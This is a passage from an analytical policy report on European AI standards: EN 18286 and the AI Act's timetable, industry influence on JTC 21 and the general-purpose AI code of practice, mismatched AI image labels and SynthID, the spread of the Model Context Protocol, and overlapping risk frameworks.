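Several members of the technical committee warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, CMS reports. CEN and CENELEC replied that the changes were exceptional and temporary, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure that the drafting was more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

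The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. Its main dates show how long the route can take:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 | June 2021 |
| The Commission requests AI standards | 2023 |
| The draft goes out for public comment | 30 October 2025 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 |
| The Commission's citation takes effect | 14 October 2026 |

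EN 18286 passed its formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The other standards were still drafts in July 2026. Those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were open for public comment. Those on bias and data quality were with the Commission, and Danish Standards expected their public consultation to begin in September.

EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from public comment to adoption, and another three months to be cited. If the bias and data standards started in September and moved at the same speed, companies could rely on them from about August or September 2027. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but difficult comments or a critical review by the Commission could add that time back.

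### What presumption of conformity gives a company

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. EN 18286 turns that article into specific requirements for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes these as controls that organisations can put into practice and audit.

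A standard can give companies a legal benefit only after the Commission checks that it matches the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, effective 14 October 2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October.

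The company that sells software for ranking job applicants could design its own quality system without the standard, but it would have to show the authorities that the system satisfied Article 17. If it follows EN 18286, the authorities must presume that it meets the parts of the article that the standard covers. An annex matches the legal requirements to clauses in the standard. The authorities can still challenge the company, but they have to show that it falls short.

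The benefit is limited to the subject of the standard. The company might keep excellent records and still sell software that unfairly rejects older applicants. EN 18286 gives the company no presumption that its data are adequate or its software is accurate, because other standards cover those questions. EN 18286 is also a management-system standard, so it has the same basic limitation as ISO/IEC 42001.

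The European Commission says Europe wrote its own standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match those of the quality system that the Act requires. The Commission's AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the two were not fully aligned, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company with an ISO certificate can probably reuse some of its procedures and records, but the certificate doesn't create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

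Marketing can obscure this distinction. In July 2026, BSI advertised its British edition of EN 18286 as providing a presumption of conformity, about three months before the Commission's citation took effect. A company that bought the standard that summer got useful guidance but not yet the advertised legal benefit.

The standard also has more legal weight than the European code on labelling AI content, because under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity.

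### How a voluntary process delayed a binding law

On 19 November 2025, a month after CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The duties would have started six or twelve months, depending on the type of system, after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready. The proposal also set final dates in case the support was never ready, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

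This would have created an awkward incentive, because companies help write the standards and slow drafting could have postponed their own legal duties, up to the final date. That would have been a poor arrangement even if nobody deliberately delayed a draft.

The final law dropped the link and adopted the proposal's deadlines as fixed start dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This delays the first group by 16 months and the second by a year. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group's duties would have begun.

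The European Union gives the late standards as one reason for the change, arguing in the law that companies would face much higher costs without standards and guidance. It also blames delays in setting up national authorities and in producing other forms of guidance, including "common specifications", which the Commission can write itself when suitable standards are missing. Governments and the Commission therefore share responsibility with CEN and CENELEC.

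Companies could still comply without the standards, because the AI Act always allowed them to use other methods if they could show that those methods met its requirements. The EU could have kept the date and accepted some uncertainty, perhaps with lenient enforcement at first. Instead, it made a political decision to give companies more time, and the late standards gave it an argument for doing so.

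That argument suited much of industry. Two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to start a year after the standards were ready. The technology association CCIA Europe asked for the fixed dates that the EU later adopted. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said its members needed standards and official guidance before the rules applied. Small companies have a stronger case than large ones, because they are less able to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a general legal duty. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

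Campaign groups questioned whether the delay was necessary. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay and to other parts of the package. Niestadt notes that the Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. As a result, the harm that earlier duties might have prevented was not estimated in as much detail as the savings.

The delay could affect products long after 2027. A system already on the market before the new start date can generally stay on the market without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For example, a recruitment tool that a company launches for private employers in November 2027 can use this exemption, but under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day.

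EN 18286 is available more than a year before the duty it supports takes effect in December 2027. Companies can adopt it now, and their customers can ask them to, but no authority can yet fine a provider for lacking the quality system that Article 17 requires. The period before the deadline will show how many companies adopt a finished European standard while it is still voluntary in practice as well as in law. If adoption rises only shortly before the deadline, that would suggest the coming duty persuaded companies more than the standard's publication did.

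## Who writes the standards, and does industry control weaken them?

The charge that companies have captured Europe's AI rules combines three claims: companies hold most of the seats, they win most disputes over the text, and the resulting text protects the public less. There is fairly good evidence that companies hold a large share of the seats. The evidence on whether they win disputes is mixed, and there is little evidence on whether the public is worse off as a result.

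A membership list can show who holds the seats, but researchers need successive drafts and a record of who asked for each change to show who wins disputes. Harm to the public is the hardest to establish, because the changes companies ask for are sometimes correct. For example, dropping a test that doesn't work does not weaken a standard, even if a company asked for the change.

### The seats on JTC 21

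CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people who take part in JTC 21, the joint committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as involved. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* reports that this produced 143 names:

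| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the identified members, 55% came from corporations or consultancies. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

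The count relies on what people chose to say online, and the campaigners could not confirm every person's membership. It is also incomplete, since the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reports more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the combined share of corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on the affiliations of the 57 people missing from the count.

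The European Commission has given two different accounts of how many of the experts come from industry. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry made up the majority. In its later reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" were more than half of the experts. The results are on a private platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or how the questionnaire classified them.

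Consultants may explain much of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory groups them with corporations and points out that they don't have to disclose which clients they represent. Corporations alone make up only 38% of the members it found.

A head count also misses the influence companies can have through national standards bodies, which cast the committee's votes. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. Industry supplied 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee and over half of the 89 members of the British one, which had two members from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. This didn't give Microsoft three votes, because delegation leaders must present their national committee's agreed position, but it gave the company's staff a prominent part in reaching those positions. One anonymous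 expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions when "they all have the same line manager".

Few participants write the standards. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote. Who employs those few matters more than the overall percentages, and it has mattered even more since October 2025, when CEN-CENELEC decided to have a small group finish six delayed drafts.

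### Expertise and the cost of taking part

The Commission defends industry's role because turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes people who know how companies build AI systems, and because companies will be the main users of the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

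That is a good argument against excluding companies, but a committee could admit everyone and still publish who employs the experts.

Other groups have trouble taking part even though the committee is open to them. National bodies charge membership fees, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

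The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests. On average, the consumer body ANEC receives €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this covers standards on every subject, not only AI. The organisations cannot vote, but they have some influence over drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

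In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the EU's rules on standard-setting, partly to make it easier for smaller firms to participate. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it also wants to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. Shorter projects would cost small organisations less, but tighter deadlines would favour participants with enough staff to respond quickly.

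### A dispute that large companies lost

Corporate Europe Observatory's own investigation includes a case in which large companies failed to get the text they wanted. An expert who worked on both the European and international committees described "a big push" from American technology companies for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality-management standard. A Microsoft employee edited both the international standard and JTC 21's work on quality management.

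The two sides disagreed about the meaning of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risks to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its opportunities and profit. The committee agreed to review the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirements.

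The argument held up work on the European standard for more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but offered no proof. More than a third of the committee's drafts also closely resembled ISO and IEC texts, and company representatives edited six of the seven international standards for which the campaigners found a named editor. The resemblance alone isn't evidence that the standards are weak, because similar standards can save companies from following two sets of rules.

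The Commission's power to withhold recognition probably affected this dispute more than the number of seats did. Companies wanted a standard that would give them a presumption of conformity, and only the Commission could grant that presumption.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted societal groups to be better represented and consultants to name their clients.

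The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must subject the development of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that these standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put 13 questions to the Commission. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she quoted an earlier Commission statement that it was not responsible for the standards' content or how the standards bodies produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with the court's rulings.

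In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and check the finished standards, but said the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials followed the committee as observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also planned to assess the final standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants.

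The Commission was less willing to open the committee's papers to the public. It argued that draft standards have no legal effect until it cites them, and that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also said that it had no list of the experts' affiliations, even though it was defending the committee's balance.

In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained and asked for a meeting.

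Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and she made a series of suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the decision with a headline about that request rather than the finding of no maladministration.

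The decision is evidence against the claim that companies write European standards without public supervision. It doesn't settle whether industry weakened those standards, because the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct rather than the strictness of each requirement.

### Access to the drafting of the general-purpose AI code

The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models provides better evidence of who influenced the text, because its drafts were public. Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment.

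Companies and campaigners disagreed about who had the advantage. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, reports that model developers attended separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants mainly submitted written questions before large online meetings and voted for the ones they wanted answered. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when one participant heard that it was too late for anything but minor changes.

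Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The separate workshops are hard to reconcile with that statement, though the drafters had good reason to consult the companies that would have to implement the code.

Industry also complained, with Google telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the code as overly prescriptive. Both sides could be partly right, since companies were a minority in the general meetings but had better access outside them.

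The campaigners also objected to the consultancies that helped the Commission run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that one, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and that another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders told the campaigners that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants had less power than the drafters, but their summaries could affect which comments the drafters noticed.

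### What changed between drafts

The campaigners identified several provisions that became weaker between the second draft and the third, which appeared in March 2025. The final code of July 2025 kept some of these changes and partly reversed others:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks that providers must assess | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration | Not one of the four risks that the code names as mandatory |
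| Datasets from other organisations | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate commitment |
| Copyright infringement by models | A ban on infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards, and a ban in the terms of use |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of corporate influence. Google and Microsoft had both argued, in identical wording in lobby papers submitted to EU member states, that this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it so. This does not prove that the lobbying caused the change. The drafters also had a possible legal reason to move discrimination off the mandatory list, since the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and much simpler systems can also discriminate.

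The record on copyright is more mixed. Companies objected to a commitment to due diligence on datasets, which was weakened and then removed. But the final provision on infringing output is firmer than the third draft's "reasonable efforts", and the code still commits signatories to follow robots.txt. Rightsholders protested strongly against the third draft, and Spain was among the governments that wanted a comprehensive revision, according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by STM, a publishers' association that took part in the protest. The later changes suggest that organised opposition could also influence the text.

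Other commitments in the final code are compulsory for signatories but mainly procedural. One requires developers of the most capable models to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each major risk. They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This could improve how a company makes decisions, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk.

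Politics could also explain some of the weakening. In February 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". If the Commission wanted lighter rules, it might have accepted many of the same changes without pressure from companies, although their lobbying may have encouraged that preference. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, but this became known only in late April, after the third draft.

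### Who signed and who refused

Before the code was final, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. By August 2025, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

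Companies could refuse to sign the code, which gave them bargaining power they lacked in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. In that dispute, on JTC 21, they wanted a benefit that only the Commission could grant. With the code, the Commission needed signatures from the companies whose models it most wanted to cover. One civil-society representative told the campaigners that without those signatures the code would be "a joke". But refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the AI Act, so Meta has to meet its legal duties by other means.

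### Is capture the best explanation?

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry capture in American AI policy. Fifteen said industry exerts power through agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy. Interviews can't establish which rules would otherwise have been stricter, but this finding shows how comparing drafts can miss industry influence. If drafters never propose a measure because they expect companies to reject it, the measure won't appear in any draft.

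Something similar can happen at JTC 21. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that work often starts with no draft and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame" for everyone else.

Where drafts do exist, researchers could examine the provisions that companies and civil society wanted to change in opposite ways. Suppose there are 50, and the companies get their way on 35, or 70%. Independent engineers and lawyers review all 50 decisions without knowing who asked for what, and find good technical or legal reasons for 20 of the companies' wins and five of civil society's. That leaves 15 unexplained wins for companies and 10 for civil society, so companies have 60% of the unexplained wins. Those 15 would deserve closer study, but the original 70% would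 have exaggerated the companies' influence.

Some weak results stem from the difficulty of turning human rights into technical standards, which would remain even if companies had no seats. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, note that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy was flammable. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked how anyone could "technically translate human rights into standards".

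Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for a weak standard when a workable test already exists, as it does for sex bias in recruitment software. It is harder to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores the standard should allow. That choice is political, so the affiliations of the people making it matter more.

The lack of a penalty is another possible cause, but it affects whether companies follow a text, not what the text requires. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. The code did not change that day, so researchers can compare signatories' behavior before and after. If signatories begin to follow a commitment they had neglected,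 the earlier lack of a penalty was probably part of the problem. If they were already following the code and the harm it addresses continues, the wording is a more likely cause, and researchers would have reason to ask who argued for it.

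## Do competing forums and specifications fragment practice?

Incompatible specifications stop some AI labels from appearing. In the best-documented case, three companies mark AI images with a term from the same vocabulary but put it in different parts of the file or use different versions of the same specification. Developers who connect AI models to outside tools faced a similar problem and settled on one format within about a year, before any forum was in charge of it. Documents on managing AI risk are harder to reconcile because they differ on what counts as a serious risk.

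### Three images on three platforms

IPTC says that OpenAI, Google and Meta all mark their AI-generated images with a term from its Digital Source Type vocabulary, a standard list of the ways to make an image. OpenAI and Google put the term in a C2PA manifest, the signed record behind Content Credentials, while Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata, where photographers usually record captions and credits.

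OpenAI and Google also use different versions of the C2PA specification, and Google's manifests are more complex. IPTC used the results of Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, the March 2026 audit of platform labels, to work out which marks each platform seemed to read:

| Image from | Location of the mark | LinkedIn | Instagram | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler form | Yes | No | Yes |
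| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex form | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Photo metadata | No | Some images | Yes |

LinkedIn checked for C2PA manifests but not for IPTC's photo metadata, so it missed Meta's picture. Instagram did the reverse and missed the other two pictures. Pinterest checked for both but couldn't interpret Google's version of the manifest.

LinkedIn and Pinterest could each handle images from two of the three companies, which would produce their 67% scores if the audit used the three companies' tools equally. The mismatch may therefore explain nearly all of their missing labels. It explains less of the result for Instagram, which labeled 15 of 105 images. If 35 of the 105 came from Meta, the mismatch accounts for at most 70 of the 90 missing labels, and Instagram failed to label at least 20 images with a mark that it could read.

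The mismatch dates to at least 2024, when IPTC reported that generators would add its terms either directly to photo metadata or inside a C2PA manifest. At the time, Meta planned to label images from Google, OpenAI and four other companies. Two years later, Instagram apparently didn't check the places where Google and OpenAI put their marks.

IPTC recommends that every generator use both methods. If Meta added a simple C2PA manifest, and OpenAI and Google added the photo metadata, all three platforms could read all three images without changing their software. But ordinary photo metadata has no signature, so someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could add a tag marking it as AI-generated.

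Instagram's side of the problem may be shrinking. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that Instagram will support C2PA. The technology blog Jetstream describes a narrower plan, in which Instagram will label photos and videos taken with the Google Pixel camera app as authentic. Once Instagram can read the C2PA manifests in those files, labelling OpenAI's images should take little extra engineering.

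Until then, a LinkedIn user who often sees labels on Google's and OpenAI's images could reasonably take an unlabelled Meta image for a photograph. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned of unexpected consequences for online trust.

### Where SynthID fits

SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, is a pattern in the pixels of an image or video, or in the frequencies of a recording. Its detector can find the pattern even after a screenshot has removed the metadata. However, heavy editing or compression can weaken it, and EBU Spotlight found that the detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image.

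Several competitors have adopted SynthID. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and Google (2026) announced in May that OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the audio company ElevenLabs would follow. In June Apple (2026) said photos edited with its AI would carry the watermark. Pictures from Apple's image generator will too, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026).

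Google opened its SynthID detector to the public on 6 October 2026. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector recognised media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao at launch. Support for Apple's models was due "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). The portal bans bulk checks by software, so a social platform can't use it to screen every upload.

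Good performance may have made SynthID attractive to rivals. Rijo cites an October 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers tested a version of SynthID for outside partners. It detected 99.72% of marked images after the most damaging alterations tested, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%. Google ran these tests itself, and they did not measure the public portal's accuracy.

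Technically, SynthID complements Content Credentials. A credential can record which tool made an image and how someone later edited it, while the watermark mainly shows that a participating company's AI was involved. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for using both. Google DeepMind's researchers had reason to promote their own method, but *SynthID-Image* (2025) also says that it needs to be part of a set of tools that includes C2PA.

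The two can still compete for a company's support. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that metadata is too easy to remove and recommends watermarks for studying the whole media environment, for example to estimate how much content is synthetic. Such estimates can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a verdict on one photograph, because researchers can correct a total if they know how often the detector fails.

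Apple may use SynthID without Content Credentials. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) reports that a test version of Apple's iPhone software referred to a separate system for authenticating photographs, and compares that system to C2PA. If Apple releases the system, news organisations may have to check one kind of record for iPhone photos and another for photos from Pixel phones or Sony cameras.

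Competition between watermarks is more direct. Meta's Content Seal is proprietary and works with neither SynthID nor C2PA, according to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*. TikTok has another detector for content from its parent company's tools. Someone checking an image of unknown origin may therefore need to try Google's, Meta's and TikTok's detectors, and all three could miss an image from a fourth company. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, from Australia's ADM+S Centre, criticises this need to use several tools.

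SynthID has reduced the number of watermarks people need to check for, but no forum organised that change. Google offered its technology to other companies, and it controls the public detector. C2PA's members can help change the Content Credentials specification, while SynthID's adopters depend more on one competitor.

### How rivals came to share the Model Context Protocol

An AI model that books travel or edits code needs access to calendars, databases and other outside tools. Without a common format, developers have to write a connector for every combination of AI application and tool. Ten applications and 200 tools could require 2,000 connectors, but only 210 with a common format, because each application and each tool would need just one.

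The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides that format. Anthropic developed it for its own teams and released it publicly in November 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025, according to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security study of a related protocol. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers (programs that make tools available through MCP) and over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP development kits. Automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers was probably much smaller.

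MCP moved to a forum only after this. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation listed eight top-tier members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to The Stack, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. Anthropic said that MCP's own governance would not change.

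MCP was already the dominant standard when the foundation received it, and the foundation could not have caused adoption that happened before the foundation existed. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives much of the credit to Anthropic's decision to make MCP open from the start, which let GitHub and Microsoft help build it. Some companies may also have expected Anthropic to give up control eventually, but they had a simpler reason to adopt MCP, since each new connection made their products more useful.

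MCP has continued to spread under the foundation, though more slowly than in its first year. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports over 110 million monthly downloads, about 13% more than at the transfer. Growth often slows once the largest companies have joined, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the foundation's influence.

The foundation is more likely to matter by keeping companies on compatible versions. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) points out that interoperability depends on lasting procedures for testing products and managing changes, as well as on message formats. A major revision of MCP was under review in mid-2026. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI implement it incompatibly, their users could face the problem Pinterest had with two versions of C2PA.

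A forum is more likely to have helped the adoption of Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets AI agents communicate with each other. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, as *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since built it into their cloud services. But Google had recruited more than 50 partners before the transfer, so this case doesn't clearly separate the foundation's influence from Google's either. A2A and MCP do different jobs, so a company can use both without duplicating work.

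MCP standardizes how an application connects to a tool, but not whether an AI agent should use that tool. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes MCP as "tool-centric by design", because it specifies what an agent can do. Two companies could offer the same file-deletion tool through MCP while only one requires a person to approve each deletion.

### Where documents on AI risk overlap

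Formal documents on AI risk share many of the same basic steps. Dhiman compared ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act. Under all three, companies should manage risks throughout a system's life, keep records, provide for human oversight and pay attention to suppliers. Leading developers' safety frameworks include some of the same steps but focus on severe risks from their most capable models.

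The four approaches differ most in how they define a serious risk and what evidence they require:

| | What it covers | How it identifies serious risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | A company's management system | The company's own assessment | Certificate and audit records |
| **NIST framework** | Risk management over a system's life | Measurement in context | The company's own records |
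| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Particular AI systems | Legal categories based on intended use | Technical documents and a conformity assessment |
| **Developers' frameworks** | The most capable models | Thresholds set by each developer | The developer's tests and reports |

Dhiman uses a bank's credit-scoring system to show how the results can conflict. The EU Act classifies the system as high-risk because credit scoring is on its list. The bank might assess the same system under the NIST framework and find only a modest risk left after its precautions. Both results can be correct, but the second doesn't release the bank from its legal duties. Dhiman therefore recommends recording the two results separately instead of averaging them.

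Even ISO's own documents use different concepts for handling risk. ISO 31000, its general guide to risk management, uses "risk treatment", which includes transferring or accepting a risk. ISO Guide 51, on safety, uses "risk reduction", which means making harm less likely or less severe. Because of this difference, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts "risk reduction". For example, a developer that bought insurance against lawsuits over cyberattacks its model assisted would have treated a financial risk under ISO 31000, but the attacks would be just as likely.

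The most important gaps concern how much risk is acceptable and who checks that judgement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks also don't fully align with international risk-management standards, and there are no standardised external audits of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites earlier research that found unclear thresholds, weak risk oversight and too little harmonisation between companies.

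Formal standards don't yet fill these gaps. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) finds that existing governance frameworks often lack concrete methods for auditing unexpected behaviour in the most advanced models. Dhiman likewise concludes that general-purpose models and AI agents are outpacing all three documents he compared. A developer can therefore have overlapping instructions to assign responsibilities and keep records but no agreed way to decide whether its model is too dangerous to release.

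### Duplication, forum shopping and experiment

When separate teams handle these documents, they tend to build separate lists of AI systems, risk records and monitoring reports. Suppose three documents have 40 requirements each and 25 of them are common to all three. Separate teams would prepare evidence for 120 requirements. A shared system would need to cover the 25 common requirements once and the other 15 from each document:

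25 + (3 × 15) = 70.

In this invented example, sharing evidence removes 42% of the work. Dhiman argues that real companies could make similar savings but leaves measuring them to later research. Sharing also carries the risk that staff may assume a control that satisfies one document satisfies another. A company-wide policy on data quality might help with ISO certification, for example, without showing that the data in a particular recruitment tool meet the EU's requirements.

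Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which a company chooses the forum whose rules suit it best. Colorado's original AI law would have made this easy, because a company that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could have based its legal defence on the NIST framework instead of ISO/IEC 42001. The law's repeal leaves researchers little chance to see which option companies preferred.

American technology companies came closer to forum shopping when they pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which defines risk more loosely. They may also have wanted to avoid following two standards, which is a legitimate reason to prefer an international one. Their push failed, probably because only the European Commission could grant the legal benefit they wanted. Forum shopping is harder when a regulator, customer or court specifies which document it will accept.

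There is little evidence that companies routinely choose the weakest AI standard. Researchers could look for it by comparing companies' safety records with the standards they later chose. Forum shopping would be a plausible explanation if companies with poor records consistently chose standards that required no outside checks, while similar companies with better records chose stricter ones. The comparison would need to account for company size, because a small firm may avoid certification simply to save money.

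Some variety is useful while researchers still don't know which safety methods work. A single early standard could commit the whole industry to a poor test, and companies might keep using it because their contracts and software depend on it. Image marking has benefited from different methods because metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances, and OpenAI now uses both. But little is gained when Meta and OpenAI put the same IPTC term in different parts of a file.

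Developers' safety frameworks differ both in their safeguards and thresholds and in their tests and definitions. Trying different safeguards and thresholds may be useful, because nobody has established the right ones. But if each company also uses its own tests and definitions, outsiders can't tell which approach worked better. Suppose two developers run the same test of whether a model can help a novice plan a biological attack, and one adds safeguards at a score of 30, the other at 50. Reviewers can then check whether models scoring between 30 and 50 gave novices meaningful help, and use the answer to judge the higher threshold. If the developers had used different tests, the two scores would not be comparable.

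## What would make a safety standard change practice?

A safety standard is most likely to change what AI developers do if outsiders can test its requirements, a named party is responsible for meeting them, an independent party checks compliance, the results are public and failure has consequences. No programme has added these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The conditions matter mainly for standards that burden adopters more than they benefit them. The Model Context Protocol, which companies gained from adopting, spread without auditors or penalties.

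### The cases behind the conditions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked testable requirements. It set no waste target, so even outside certifiers could not fail a company over its waste. Content Credentials are much easier to test, so Indicator could measure TikTok's improvement without the company's cooperation.

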